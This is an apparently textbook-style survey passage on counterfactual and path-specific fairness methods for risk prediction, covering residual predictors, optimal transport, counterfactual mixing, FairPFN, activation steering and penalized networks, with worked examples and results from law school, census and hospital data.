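An ordinary model that predicts X + 2W gives her 0.8 in reality and 3.8 in the counterfactual, so it is far from fair. Only one noise value fits her record here. When several values fit, the first step gives a probability distribution over them, which is why the definition compares probabilities.

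Kusner and colleagues make the comparison for each person because opposite effects can cancel out in an average, as in the company that favored young men and older women.

The definition restricts only the attribute's causal effect on the prediction. A predictor may still use confounders, so the spurious influence can remain. It may also use causes of the attribute. For example, if the protected attributes include race but not the mother's race, the predictor may use the mother's race. Kusner and colleagues see this as a problem with the choice of protected attributes, and expect that developers will usually want to include the mother's race.

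### Three ways to build a fair predictor

The simplest way to keep predictions unchanged is to use only variables that the attribute does not influence. Developers then need to know only which variables those are, but almost none in health records qualify. In the heart attack model, every test, diagnosis and prescription is a mediator. That leaves race and the number of days with a visit, and sex may influence that number too.

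In their own test case, Kusner and colleagues predicted the first-year grades of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools from college grades and entrance exam scores. They had no usable variables either, because they believed that race and sex had influenced both predictors.

"Counterfactual Fairness" predicts law students' first-year grades from an inferred background variable. It assumes that each student has a level of knowledge, independent of race and sex, that affects college grades, entrance exam scores and first-year grades. It fits equations in which each score depends on knowledge, race and sex, estimates each student's knowledge, and trains a predictor on that estimate alone. A clinical version might infer the severity of a patient's heart disease from the record, allowing for the influence of sex on which tests doctors order. Developers would have to defend their choice of hidden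 variable on medical grounds, because they cannot confirm it from the data.

The third way uses residuals. Kusner and colleagues predicted each score from race and sex, subtracted the prediction from the actual score, and used only the remainder. A student whose exam score is 5 points above the average for her race and sex has a residual of 5. The method assumes that background factors simply add to the effects of race and sex.

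The root mean squared error was 0.873 for a model with all the variables, 0.894 for one without race and sex, 0.918 for one using residuals, and 0.929 for one using inferred knowledge. Residuals keep more of the information in the scores but require a stronger assumption.

The researchers tested the two ordinary models for fairness by generating counterfactual students from their knowledge model. Changing a student's race changed the predictions, while changing sex made little difference because sex barely affected the scores. The test's reliability depends on the knowledge model, which the researchers assumed to be true.

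### Effects that cancel

In the linear example, the average of W is 0 for people with X = 0 and 1 for people with X = 1. The residual is therefore W − X, and the fair predictor is 2(W − X). The best-fitting version adds a constant of 1.5, which changes none of the effects. The averages needed for the effects are:

- with X = 0 and the record W(0): 2 × (0 − 0) = 0
- with X = 1 and the record W(0): 2 × (0 − 1) = −2
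- with X = 1 and the record W(1): 2 × (1 − 1) = 0

The direct effect is −2, the indirect effect is 0 − (−2) = +2, and the total effect is 0. The person with W = 0.4 now gets 0.8 in both versions.

The predictor subtracts the amount that X added to the record, so it needs X as an input for every new patient. If two people have the same W but differ in X, their scores will also be 2 points apart. A hospital that used this predictor with race as X would face the same legal risk as it would with the race term that Kilbertus and colleagues' correction adds.

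The predictor also does badly in common audits. Flipping the attribute field shows a direct effect of 1 in the ordinary model and −2 in the fair one, so the fair model appears to discriminate twice as much. It also fails a test that requires zero effect along each pathway. In this example, a linear predictor would pass that test only if it ignored both X and W.

Kusner and colleagues use an example to show why using the attribute can be fair. Suppose aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. People of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. An insurer that prices by car color alone overcharges people of that race. If the insurer includes race in a linear regression, the model can subtract the part of the preference for red that comes from race, and what remains is evidence of aggressive driving.

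Plecko and Bareinboim give an example in which the cancellation looks unfair. One gender performs one point better at work on average, and the company pays the other gender one point extra. Average pay is equal, and the total effect of gender on pay is zero, although the company sets pay partly by gender.

Silva (2024), one of the four people who proposed counterfactual fairness, answers in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that the criterion is for choosing what information a predictor may use, not for judging existing salaries. If performance is a legitimate basis for pay, developers should exempt the pathway through performance, as path-specific versions of the criterion allow.

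This defense of the definition is reasonable, but it means that the full version suits only cases where no consequence of the attribute is a legitimate basis for prediction, and medicine has few such cases. In a lupus model, using residuals would remove the sex difference in antibody levels along with the sex difference in how often doctors refer patients to specialists.

### Whether counterfactual fairness amounts to demographic parity

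With its constant, the residual predictor averages 1.5 in both groups, although the actual outcomes average 0 and 3. Demographic parity also requires equal predictions across groups. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue that this connection between the two criteria holds in general, and they present a theorem for each direction.

A counterfactually fair predictor depends only on background factors, so it satisfies demographic parity if those factors have the same distribution among men and women. A supplement to Kusner and colleagues' paper earlier gave conditions under which this holds, and *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves it for the Berkeley case when there is no confounding. Under that assumption, Berkeley's unequal admission rates alone rule out counterfactual fairness, even if the whole gap came from the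 departments that women chose.

Silva accepts that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in the simplest causal graph but shows that this fails in others. A counterfactually fair model may use confounders, so if men visit doctors more often and developers treat visits as a confounder, the model can still predict higher average risk for men.

The second theorem is that developers can modify any predictor that satisfies demographic parity to make it counterfactually fair. The proof uses the prediction itself as the estimate of the person's background factors. By definition, changing the person's sex does not change those factors, so the prediction stays the same.

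Silva objects that labeling a number a background factor does not make it a cause of someone's record. This matters in the linear example, which has so far assumed that each person has one noise value regardless of sex. Suppose instead that everyone has two independent noise values, one that applies if X = 0 and another if X = 1. The data would look the same, because each person's data reflect only one of the two values, and even a randomized experiment could not distinguish the two models. The predictor 2(W − X) would still satisfy demographic parity. But changing a person's X would now replace her noise value with an unrelated one, and her prediction would typically rise or fall by nearly 3 points.

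Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that the second direction fails when the causal model is already specified. Their theorem covers the case where the analyst can choose any model, including one built to fit the predictor. The theorem is therefore correct but much weaker than the claim in the paper's title. To find out whether sex affects its predictions, a hospital needs a model of how sex affects records, and it cannot find out from a model chosen to make the predictor look fair.

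Rosenblatt and Witter ran more useful experiments, repeating the law school study and adding two simple methods that aim only for demographic parity. Both methods find a student's position within her own group and give her the prediction at the same position in the whole population. Only one assumes that the predictions follow a normal distribution. The last column gives the p-value from a test of whether predictions differ between the four groups formed by race and sex, so a tiny value means that demographic parity fails.

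| Predictor | Root mean squared error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All variables | 0.881 | below 0.001 |
| Without race and sex | 0.933 | below 0.001 |
| Inferred knowledge | 0.936 | 0.951 |
| Residuals | 0.908 | below 0.001 |
| Position in group, normal distribution | 0.919 | 0.983 |
| Position in group, any distribution | 0.921 | 0.998 |

The simple methods were more accurate than predicting from inferred knowledge, and their predictions were just as even between groups. Predicting from residuals was more accurate still but failed the test. Subtracting averages does not give the groups the same distribution if their scores also differ in spread or shape, so the failure suggests that the additive model was wrong for these data.

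Rosenblatt and Witter also want a fair method to preserve the ranking of people within each group. Their simple methods do this by design, but the methods from Kusner and colleagues' paper greatly changed the ranking of 40 sampled Black men. Silva sees no reason to preserve the ranking of a predictor that developers consider unfair, and notes that the law school data predict grades so poorly that any ranking of 40 people is unstable.

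Comparing the distributions of predictions between groups is a simple test of a classifier. If there are no confounders and no hidden factor connects the attribute with the record, unequal distributions prove that the classifier is not counterfactually fair. If there are confounders, the comparison has to be among people with the same confounder values. Equal distributions don't prove that the classifier is counterfactually fair, because changes in individual predictions may cancel out.

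### Constructing the record a patient would have had

Most later methods need an explicit counterfactual record for each patient. For a single continuous variable, the usual approach is to match percentiles. For example, a woman whose test result is at the 70th percentile among women gets, in her counterfactual record, the result at the 70th percentile among men.

With several variables, optimal transport turns the women's distribution of records into the men's with the least total change. It needs no causal graph, but the results are often hard to interpret, and for most distributions developers have to recalculate the mapping to include new patients. Plečko and Meinshausen's 2020 method instead follows a causal graph, adjusting each variable based on its causes. Developers can use it to give everyone the record they would have had as a woman, then train an ordinary classifier on the adapted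 data.

Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic (2025), in *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness*, connect the two approaches. Suppose sex affects the number of cardiac tests, and both sex and tests affect the number of prescriptions. Their method would work like this:

1. A woman has had two tests, which puts her at the 60th percentile among women. The 60th percentile among men is three tests, so her counterfactual record has three.
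2. Her four prescriptions put her at the 80th percentile among women with two tests. Her counterfactual number is the 80th percentile among men with three tests.

Developers can explain each step to a clinician and apply the same mapping to new patients. But they need the full causal graph, which the standard fairness model was meant to make unnecessary. The theory also assumes continuous variables, and a yes-or-no diagnosis has no percentiles to match. Matching percentiles also assumes that a woman would have had the same rank among men as she has among women, and Silva shows that no data can confirm this kind of assumption.

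Inferred background variables such as knowledge leave out a lot of useful information. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2024) address this problem in *Towards Counterfactual Fairness through Auxiliary Variables* by adding a second hidden variable, which stands for the causes of the attribute itself, and a setting that controls how much the predictor can learn from it. Raising the setting favors fairness over accuracy. Their fairness argument assumes that the attribute does not influence the new variable, but in practice the model infers that variable from data that include the attribute.

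### Augmentation, pairing and mixing

Once developers have counterfactual records, they can add them to the training data, a method called counterfactual data augmentation. Each patient appears twice, once with her actual sex and record and once with the counterfactual ones, and both copies are labeled with her actual outcome. The classifier learns to make similar predictions for both.

Developers can also penalize the difference between the two scores during training. They usually compare log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), instead of probabilities. Predictions of 10% and 20% then differ by 0.81, and predictions of 1% and 2% by 0.70. This makes the penalty useful for rare diseases, where doubling the risk adds only a percentage point or two.

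Augmentation and pairing encourage fairness without guaranteeing it. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, found a way to guarantee it if the counterfactual records are correct. They take any existing model f, run it on the patient's actual and counterfactual data, and average the results:

P(X = x) × f(w, x) + P(X = x′) × f(w′, x′)

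Here w′ is the record the patient would have had with attribute x′, and the weights are the shares of the population with each value of the attribute. A patient and her counterfactual version get the same two predictions with the same weights, so their averages are equal. The averaging works even with a model that a hospital bought and cannot retrain. Grabowicz and colleagues also average over values of the attribute, but they keep the record fixed, so their method leaves the indirect effect in place.

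In the linear example, the full model predicts 0.8 for a person with X = 0 and W = 0.4, and 3.8 for her counterfactual version, an average of 2.3. The residual predictor with its constant also gives 1.5 + 2 × 0.4 = 2.3, and it matches the average for everyone else too.

Zhou and colleagues proved that if f is the best unconstrained model, no counterfactually fair predictor is more accurate than this average. The proof assumes that the attribute is independent of the background factors, and that each record corresponds to exactly one set of background factors once the attribute is known. Yes-or-no variables violate the second assumption, since many patients with different background factors can have the same "no" for a cardiac test.

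The theorem also gives the least possible loss from counterfactual fairness. For squared error, it is

Var(X) × E[(E[Y | U, X = 1] − E[Y | U, X = 0])²]

The term in parentheses is how much the attribute changes the expected outcome for someone with given background factors. In the linear example it is 3 for everyone, and the variance of X is 0.25, so the least possible excess loss is 0.25 × 9 = 2.25. The residual predictor reaches this minimum: its mean squared error is 3.25, compared with 1 for the full model.

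For classifiers trained on log loss, making predictions unchanged under a counterfactual attribute raises the loss by at least the information that the attribute provides about the outcome when the background factors are already known. Suppose every patient's risk would be 10% as a woman and 20% as a man, and half the patients are men. The best fair model predicts 15% for everyone, which raises the average log loss from 0.413 to 0.423. If the attribute has no effect on the outcome, the minimum increase is zero.

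Errors in the counterfactual records make the average less fair, but only in proportion to their size. If the model's prediction changes by at most 2 points for each unit of W, and each counterfactual W is wrong by at most 0.1, the remaining total effect is at most 0.2 points.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on simulated data. With correct counterfactuals, mixing and two earlier methods were all perfectly fair, and mixing had the lowest error. Mixing also performed best when they added noise to the counterfactuals. They also found that an ordinary model can predict poorly on estimated counterfactual records, which may be unlike anything in its training data. Augmenting the training data before mixing reduced this problem in a simulated version of the law school data. They used a simulation because no real dataset contains true counterfactuals to compare against.

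### A clinical version that depends on the outcome

Counterfactual fairness suits decisions where everybody wants the same prediction, such as a low risk of default on a loan, but patients mostly want an accurate prediction. If a woman with lupus would not have developed it as a man, a predictor that gives her and her male counterfactual the same risk is wrong about at least one of them.

For this reason, Pfohl, Duan and colleagues proposed individual equalized counterfactual odds in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*. They define patients' benefit from a classifier as 1 minus a penalty for each kind of error. Among people who will have the outcome, the only possible error is a missed case, and among everyone else it is a false alarm. Giving men and women equal average benefit within each of these groups therefore amounts to equalized odds.

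Pfohl and colleagues then replace the comparison between groups with a comparison between two versions of one patient:

P(Ŷ(X←x) | W = w, Y(X←x) = y, X = x) = P(Ŷ(X←x′) | W = w, Y(X←x′) = y, X = x)

If a woman has a heart attack and would also have had one as a man, her predicted risk must be the same as it would have been if she were a man. If she would not have had one as a man, the two risks may differ. A perfectly accurate predictor would meet this criterion, but it would violate ordinary counterfactual fairness whenever sex affects the disease.

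To train such a predictor h, they minimize the sum of three terms for each patient. Here w′ and y′ are the record and outcome she would have had with attribute x′, and J is the usual log loss:

- J(h(w, x), y), the error of the prediction for the actual patient
- λ₁ × J(h(w′, x′), y′), the error of the prediction for her counterfactual version
- λ₂ × (log-odds of h(w′, x′) − log-odds of h(w, x))², which applies only if y = y′

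When the attribute has more than two values, the second and third terms are sums over all the alternatives. If the predictions are 10% and 20% and the outcomes match, the squared difference in the third term is 0.66. If the outcomes differ, the term is zero. The second term also distinguishes this method from Zhou and colleagues' augmentation, which keeps the patient's actual outcome for both copies.

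A variational autoencoder generates the counterfactual records and outcomes. It consists of two neural networks. The first infers a patient's background factors from her record and attribute, and the second generates a record and outcome from background factors and an attribute. To get a counterfactual, Pfohl and colleagues keep the inferred factors and run the second network with a different attribute. An extra penalty pushes the inferred factors toward the same distribution in every group, so that they don't carry information about the attribute.

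Pfohl and colleagues applied this method to 129,633 hospital patients whose records had 368,117 possible features. It reduced ranking accuracy slightly for predicting long stays and more for predicting deaths. Their causal graph has no arrow from the record to the outcome, so a treatment in the record cannot affect whether the patient dies. They also warn that the criterion has a clear meaning only within the world as the autoencoder models it, so a classifier that looks fair there may be unfair in reality.

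Bias in the outcome label is another problem. If doctors miss heart attacks in women, some women would have had a different recorded outcome as men. The criterion allows different predictions in exactly these cases. It therefore suits outcomes such as death better than diagnoses that depend on a doctor's judgment.

### Tabular foundation models and activation steering

Researchers have recently tried to avoid specifying a causal model. TabPFN is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, trained on millions of artificial data tables generated from random structural causal models. It makes predictions on a new table without further training. *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (2026) examines whether this training alone improves fairness between groups, since a model that has learned stable causal relationships might rely less on accidental correlations with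 race or sex.

Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025), in *FairPFN*, changed the training to aim for counterfactual fairness:

1. Generate a random causal model with a protected attribute, and produce a table of biased data from it.
2. Delete all the arrows that leave the attribute, and calculate the outcomes again.
3. Give the transformer the biased table, and train it to predict the recalculated outcomes.

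They repeated this for about 1.5 million causal models, which took three days on one graphics card. A user then only has to supply a table and say which column is the protected attribute. In the linear example, deleting the arrows leaves an outcome equal to twice one noise term plus a second noise term, so the ideal prediction is again 2(W − X).

FairPFN makes the causal assumptions less visible but still depends on them. Many causal models can fit the same table of data, and FairPFN's predictions in effect average over the ones its training made plausible. The causal models used in training all have a protected attribute with two values and no confounders. In a hospital database where visits are a confounder, FairPFN may treat the association between visits and sex as an effect of sex and remove it.

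Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, change a trained model's internal calculations as it makes a prediction, without retraining it. They used TabPFN to predict urinary tract infections in children under two, from seven yes-or-no variables including race, and to predict reoffending in Broward County. They ran the model on pairs of actual and counterfactual records and saved the activations, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. The difference between the two sets of activations gave a direction associated with race. They then shifted the activations along that direction for every new prediction to reduce the influence of race.

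The researchers made some counterfactuals by changing only the race field and others by also having a small language model rewrite the rest of the record. They discarded about a third of the rewritten infection records and a quarter of the rewritten reoffending records because these contradicted a causal graph estimated from the data. The table shows the results at one steering strength. The effect of race is the average size of the change in predicted probability when race changes, and all figures are in percentage points.

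| Direction learned from | Tested on | Change in effect of race | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections, race field changed | Infections | −15.4 | −5.5 |
| Infections, race field changed | Reoffending | −8.9 | −4.3 |
| Reoffending, race field changed | Infections | −12.5 | −1.0 |
| Reoffending, race field changed | Reoffending | +16.5 | −2.5 |
| Infections, record rewritten | Infections | −2.1 | 0 |
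| Infections, record rewritten | Reoffending | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Reoffending, record rewritten | Infections | −8.8 | 0 |
| Reoffending, record rewritten | Reoffending | −4.6 | −0.6 |

Steering reduced the effect in seven of the eight cases, and a direction learned on one task usually worked on the other, which suggests that TabPFN represents race similarly in both tasks. In the remaining case, the effect fell slightly at low steering strengths and then rose sharply at higher ones, so developers would have to check the steering strength for each new task.

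The largest reductions are less impressive than they look, because when only the race field changes, the whole effect is direct and deleting that field would remove it. When the records were rewritten, most of the reduction was still in the direct effect, and the indirect effect stayed the same or rose slightly in several cases. Anderson and colleagues suggest learning a direction from the indirect effect instead, but have not yet tried it.

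## Blocking chosen causal pathways during training or resampling

Path-specific fairness is less strict than counterfactual fairness because it requires only that sex have no effect on the prediction along the pathways developers judge unfair. Developers can enforce it by changing the training data, the way they fit the model, or the patient's record at prediction time.

### Repairing the training data

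Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016), in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, repair the data before anyone trains a classifier. In their example, race may influence a loan decision directly, through zip code, or through income. They accept income as a reason to refuse a loan, but not zip code. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Learn a causal graph from the data.
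2. Estimate the direct effect of the attribute on the outcome, and its effect along all pathways through the unjustified variables.
3. If either effect exceeds a threshold, change the probabilities of the outcome given its causes until neither does. Of all the changes that achieve this, choose the one that alters the joint probabilities least, measured by the sum of squared changes.
4. Generate a new dataset from the altered probabilities and train any classifier on it.

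The earlier example of cardiac tests shows what the third step does. Of the women, 40% had the test, against 60% of the men, and the direct effect of sex on heart attacks was 1.4 percentage points. If half the patients are women and the threshold is zero, the smallest repair is:

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had the test | 10% | 10.75% | 12% | 11.67% |
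| Did not have the test | 4% | 4.50% | 5% | 3.88% |

The direct effect is now zero, but only on average. Among people who had the test, the rate is still 0.92 points higher for men than for women, while among those who did not, it is 0.62 points lower for men.

In US census data, Zhang, Wu and Wu found that sex affected the chance of a high income by 2.5 percentage points directly and by 17.5 points through marital status. Repairing the data reduced these effects to 1.3 and 4.9 points. Two classifiers trained on the repaired data had an indirect effect of about 4 points when they scored new people, and were right 80.5% of the time.

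Zhang, Wu and Wu used a threshold of 5 percentage points, taken from the British sex discrimination law of 1975. This is far too lenient for rare diseases. The effects that Kashyap and colleagues found in recorded diagnoses were all 1.8 points or less, so this procedure would not have corrected any of them. The procedure also uses tables of probabilities, which become unmanageable with many variables. Zhang, Wu and Wu reduced every census variable to two values to make the graph feasible to learn, and a record of 768 continuous features would be infeasible.

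### Fitting a model of a fair world

Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, use statistical models in place of tables, so their method can handle more variables. Developers supply a causal graph, the unfair pathways, and a lower and upper bound on the effect along them. The method then finds the parameters α that make the observed data most likely, among those that respect the bounds:

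maximize L(data; α) subject to ε_l ≤ estimated unfair effect ≤ ε_u

The result approximates what Nabi and Shpitser call a fair world, the distribution closest to the real one among those where the unfair effect is within the bounds.

However, new patients' records come from the real world and still contain the unfair influence. Nabi and Shpitser deal with this by averaging over every variable whose model the constraint may have changed. If that includes the mediators, the prediction depends only on the attribute and the confounders. With some estimators of the effect, it depends on the confounders alone. They regard this loss of information as unavoidable because they consider it discriminatory to use the information as effectively as possible.

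The loss was severe in the census data, where Nabi and Shpitser wanted to remove the direct effect of sex on income and its effect through marital status. In the unconstrained model, changing women's sex to male, and their marital status to what it would be if they were men, would have made their odds of a high income about three times higher. Constraining this odds ratio to between 0.95 and 1.05 lowered accuracy from 82% to 72%. Later work on the same data treats about 74% as the accuracy of a dummy classifier, so the averaged model was no more accurate than that baseline.

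Accuracy fell much less for predicting reoffending, where they removed only the direct effect of race. It was 67.8% for the full model, 66.4% with the constraint, and 64.0% when they dropped race. The constrained model could still use race as long as the average effect stayed near zero, which may explain part of its advantage over the model without race.

The constraint limits the actual effect only as well as that effect is estimated. Nabi and Shpitser simulated data with a true direct effect of about 3, then deliberately used a wrong model of the outcome and constrained the effect to between −0.5 and 0.5. The constraint appeared to hold, but the remaining effect was 3.07 when measured with an estimator that did not rely on the outcome model. They recommend such estimators whenever developers choose the outcome model for its predictive accuracy.

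They also criticize Zhang, Wu and Wu for repairing the training data but not the records of new people. This criticism is weaker than it looks because the repair changes only the outcome's probabilities. New people's features therefore still follow the same distribution as those in the repaired data.

### Correcting the record at prediction time

Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, keep the patient's own information and remove only the unfair part of it. Suppose that X is 1 for men, V is the number of visits to a cardiologist, and F is the number of abnormal findings in the record:

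- V = X + noise
- F = X + V + noise
- score = X + 2V + F

Men have one more visit because doctors refer them more readily, and each visit leads to one more finding. The X term in the equation for F represents a real difference in disease. The developers therefore accept the pathway from sex to findings but reject the direct effect of sex and every pathway through visits.

A man with three visits and five findings has an ordinary score of 1 + 6 + 5 = 12. His fair score takes four steps:

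1. Infer his noise terms, which are 3 − 1 = 2 for visits and 5 − 1 − 3 = 1 for findings.
2. Recompute his visits as if he were a woman, which gives 0 + 2 = 2.
3. Recompute his findings with his actual sex and the corrected visits, which gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.
4. Recompute the score without the direct effect, which gives 0 + 4 + 4 = 8.

The correction removes the whole unfair effect of 4 points, of which 1 is direct, 2 come through visits, and 1 comes through the findings that visits produce. Counterfactual fairness would also have removed the accepted difference in disease, giving a score of 7. Averaging over visits and findings would give every man the same score.

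Because real records rarely follow linear equations, Chiappa and Gillam fit the system with neural networks and give each mediator that needs correcting a hidden variable to represent its noise. If the equations are wrong, the hidden variables absorb some of the influence of sex, which the correction then doesn't remove. To prevent this, a penalty pushes the hidden variables toward the same distribution in both sexes.

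On the census data, accuracy after correction fell as developers trained longer with this penalty. It was 81.7% before the penalty began, when the hidden variable for marital status still differed greatly between men and women. After 3,000 further steps, most of that difference was gone and accuracy was 80.2%. After 15,000, accuracy was 74.0%, which Chiappa and Gillam equate with that of a dummy classifier. It is unclear whether the penalty has to destroy this much information or a better one would preserve it.

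Developers must also choose which group's treatment to use as the baseline. In the example, correcting men's scores to the female baseline lowers them by 4 points, while correcting women's scores to the male baseline would raise them by 4. Both corrections produce the same ranking but different average risks, so calibration depends on the choice. When Chiappa and Gillam altered the Berkeley admissions data to favor men and penalize women, neither sex was a suitable baseline, so they averaged over both.

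*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* similarly proposes inferring hidden variables that the attribute influences only along fair pathways, and training any predictor on those variables.

### Fair decision rules and resampling

A fair risk score does not guarantee fair outcomes, because outcomes also depend on how people act on the score and on other factors. *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2018) therefore extends the constrained fit to decision rules. In its example, staff at a child protection hotline decide which families to investigate. Race should not directly affect that decision, and it should not affect whether authorities separate a child from the family, either directly or through the hotline's decision.

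The method constrains the effect of race on each decision and, separately, on the final outcome. It then searches for the decision rule with the best expected outcome in the fair world. Applied to new people and combined with the processes the agency does not control, this rule provably produces data that satisfy the constraints. *Pragmatic Fairness* (2023) objects that the method requires complex counterfactual calculations and relies on imagining a change in the attribute. It instead examines how much fairness decision makers can achieve with the actions available to them.

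Kashyap and colleagues adapted the method to patient data and called their version causally fair resampling. They fit distributions for the attribute and the record that minimized the targeted effect, then averaged the predictions over those distributions. They could target the direct effect or the total causal effect, but not the spurious effect.

In their heart attack model, this reduced the direct effect of sex from 7.3 percentage points to 0.7, but an indirect effect of 10.7 points remained. A prediction that averaged over the whole record could have no indirect effect, so the predictions must still have depended on each patient's own record. Their description of the averaging does not explain this dependence.

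### Penalizing each effect in the loss

The constrained learning method of Plečko and Bareinboim needs no correction or averaging when it scores a patient. They train a neural network f to minimize:

prediction error + λ × [(NDE(f) − t₁)² + (NIE(f) − t₂)² + (SE₀(f) − t₃)² + (SE₁(f) − t₄)²]

NDE(f) and NIE(f) are the direct and indirect effects on the network's predictions. The spurious effect is the difference between the two group terms, SE₀ and SE₁. The penalty weight λ sets how much the constraints count relative to accuracy.

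Developers set each target t to zero if they want to remove the effect. If they permit it, they set t to the size of the same effect on the recorded outcome, so the penalty grows whether the network makes the effect larger or smaller than that.

In the earlier linear example, with X → W and an outcome of X + 2W plus noise, suppose developers remove the direct effect and permit the indirect one. The targets are 0 and 2 (with the indirect effect signed so that the two add up), and the best linear predictor for each penalty weight has these properties:

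| Penalty weight λ | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 2.09 | 1.14 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 2.02 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 1.25 |

If the loss penalized only the direct effect, a large λ would give the same model as deleting X, and proxy absorption would raise the indirect effect to 2.2. The target of 2 prevents this but raises squared error by 0.05, and it gives the same final model as averaging over X.

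Separate targets also rule out 2(W − X), the counterfactually fair predictor whose direct and indirect effects cancel.

Kashyap and colleagues describe their method as penalizing either one effect or all three, but their single-effect penalties evidently damaged the heart attack model as a whole instead of blocking one pathway. Penalizing only the direct effect of sex changed that effect from 7.3 percentage points to −2.8, and also reduced the untargeted indirect effect from 15.3 to 0.5. Penalizing only the spurious effect doubled its size, from −0.5 to −1.0, and nearly eliminated the indirect effect.

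If the recorded outcome is itself biased, holding a permitted effect at its recorded size makes the network reproduce that bias. Developers should apply the targets to predicted probabilities rather than yes-or-no labels, because the threshold used to produce labels can enlarge the effects.

### Choosing the penalty weight

If λ is too small, the constraints may fail on new patients, and if it is too large, the network predicts badly. Plečko and Bareinboim search for the smallest weight that works:

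1. Start with a range from 0 to some large number, and train a network with λ at the midpoint.
2. Estimate its effects on patients held out from training, and test statistically whether each effect equals its target.
3. If any test rejects, move to the upper half of the range. Otherwise, move to the lower half.
4. Repeat until the range is narrow enough.

For example, if the range is 0 to 100, the search first tries 50. If every effect passes, it tries 25, and if any effect fails at 25, it tries 37.5.

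A model can pass the test and still be unfair. In the linear example, λ = 1 leaves a direct effect of 0.18. A test at the usual 5% level will reject zero if the held-out data give a standard error of 0.05, but not if they give 0.10, in which case the search will move to even smaller weights. A hospital with fewer patients would therefore tend to end up with a less fair model. A safer rule is to accept a weight only when the confidence interval for each effect lies within a tolerance chosen in advance.

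The search may also end on a midpoint that failed its tests, so developers should keep the last network that passed. Because the search uses the held-out patients repeatedly, developers should make the final measurement on patients not used in the search.

Kashyap and colleagues instead tried weights between 0.1 and 100 and kept the model with the best combination of prediction error and average causal effect on validation data. This avoids models that predict very badly, but it doesn't require the effects to reach their targets.

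Both teams have published their code. Plečko and Bareinboim's networks are small, with two hidden layers of 16 units, and each of their experiments ran in under an hour on a laptop. Kashyap and colleagues' pipeline accepts any type of model and uses a common format for medical records, which should make it easier for other hospitals to try. Analysts can use faircause, Plečko and Bareinboim's R package, to measure the effects without training a new model.

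### Several mediators

When mediators influence one another, developers must specify how to treat pathways that run through more than one of them. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) separates two effects that match the visits and findings example. The first runs from sex to findings to the score, with visits held at the value for a woman. The second runs from sex through visits to the score, including through the findings that those visits produce.

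Developers cannot block every combination of pathways. Suppose they accept the direct influence of visits on the score but want to block the influence of findings that result from visits. They would have to give the same patient a man's number of visits in one equation and a woman's in another, and data cannot determine the effect in that case. Researchers call this problem a recanting witness.

Zhang, Wu and Wu respond by deleting arrows into the outcome until the problem disappears. Nabi and Shpitser call this "redefining success", because the altered graph no longer describes reality. They are right about measuring discrimination in past decisions. But developers control the equation of a new classifier, so they can leave out the findings, though they lose the legitimate information in them. For effects the data cannot determine, Nabi and Shpitser suggest constraining a larger set of pathways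 whose combined effect can be estimated, which in the example means everything through visits. This limits the objectionable part only if all the pathways in the set push the prediction in the same direction.

By default, Plečko and Bareinboim treat the whole record as one mediator, which avoids these questions. They also describe a version with a separate penalty and test for each pathway. Adding pathways unintentionally makes the search stricter, because even a perfectly fair network will fail at least one of 20 independent tests at the 5% level about 64% of the time.

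The methods also differ in what a hospital must have when it scores a new patient:

| Method | Needed to score a patient | Guarantee | Several mediators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Wu and Wu | The trained classifier and its inputs | Average effects below a threshold | Blocks all pathways through the listed variables |
| Nabi and Shpitser | Confounders, usually the attribute, and the fitted mediator models | Average effect within bounds, if the models are right | Averages over more of the record as more models are constrained |
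| Chiappa and Gillam | The attribute, the record and a full causal model | Unfair effect removed for each person, if the causal model is right | Corrects each one in causal order |
| Nabi and colleagues | A decision rule adapted to the fair world | Average effects on decisions and outcomes within bounds | Allows different mediators before each decision |
| Plečko and Bareinboim | The network's weights, the attribute, the confounders and the record | Average effects that pass tests on held-out patients | One group, or one penalty per pathway |

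For a hospital with hundreds of features, the penalized network is the most practical of these because it needs a causal model only during training. It still takes the attribute as an input, so it carries the same legal risk as a score with a race term.

### When an average hides individual effects

Most of these methods constrain averages, and the repaired cardiac data show how an average effect of zero can coexist with differences in both directions. A flexible network can exploit this too. Suppose developers in the linear example want to remove both the direct and the indirect effect, and consider this score:

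- 1.5 + 2W for people with X = 0
- 1.5 for people with X = 1

This score satisfies both of Plečko and Bareinboim's constraints. With the records of people who have X = 0, the average score is 1.5 for either value of X, so the direct effect is zero. They measure the indirect effect by changing the record only while X is 1, where the score does not depend on the record, so that effect is also zero. The mean squared error is 5.25, compared with 7.25 for giving everyone 1.5, so training would select this score over the constant one. Yet it ranks people with X = 0 by their records and gives everyone with X = 1 the same score. Measuring the effects in both directions, as Zhang, Wu and Wu do, would reveal the problem, because changing the record while X is 0 shifts the average score by 2.

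Developers can make the constraint finer by applying it within groups of similar people, as *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) does in its definition of path-specific fairness. Among people who share chosen characteristics, the expected decision must stay the same when each person's attribute is changed from its actual value along the unfair pathways. If those characteristics include everything known about a person and every pathway is unfair, the definition becomes counterfactual fairness.

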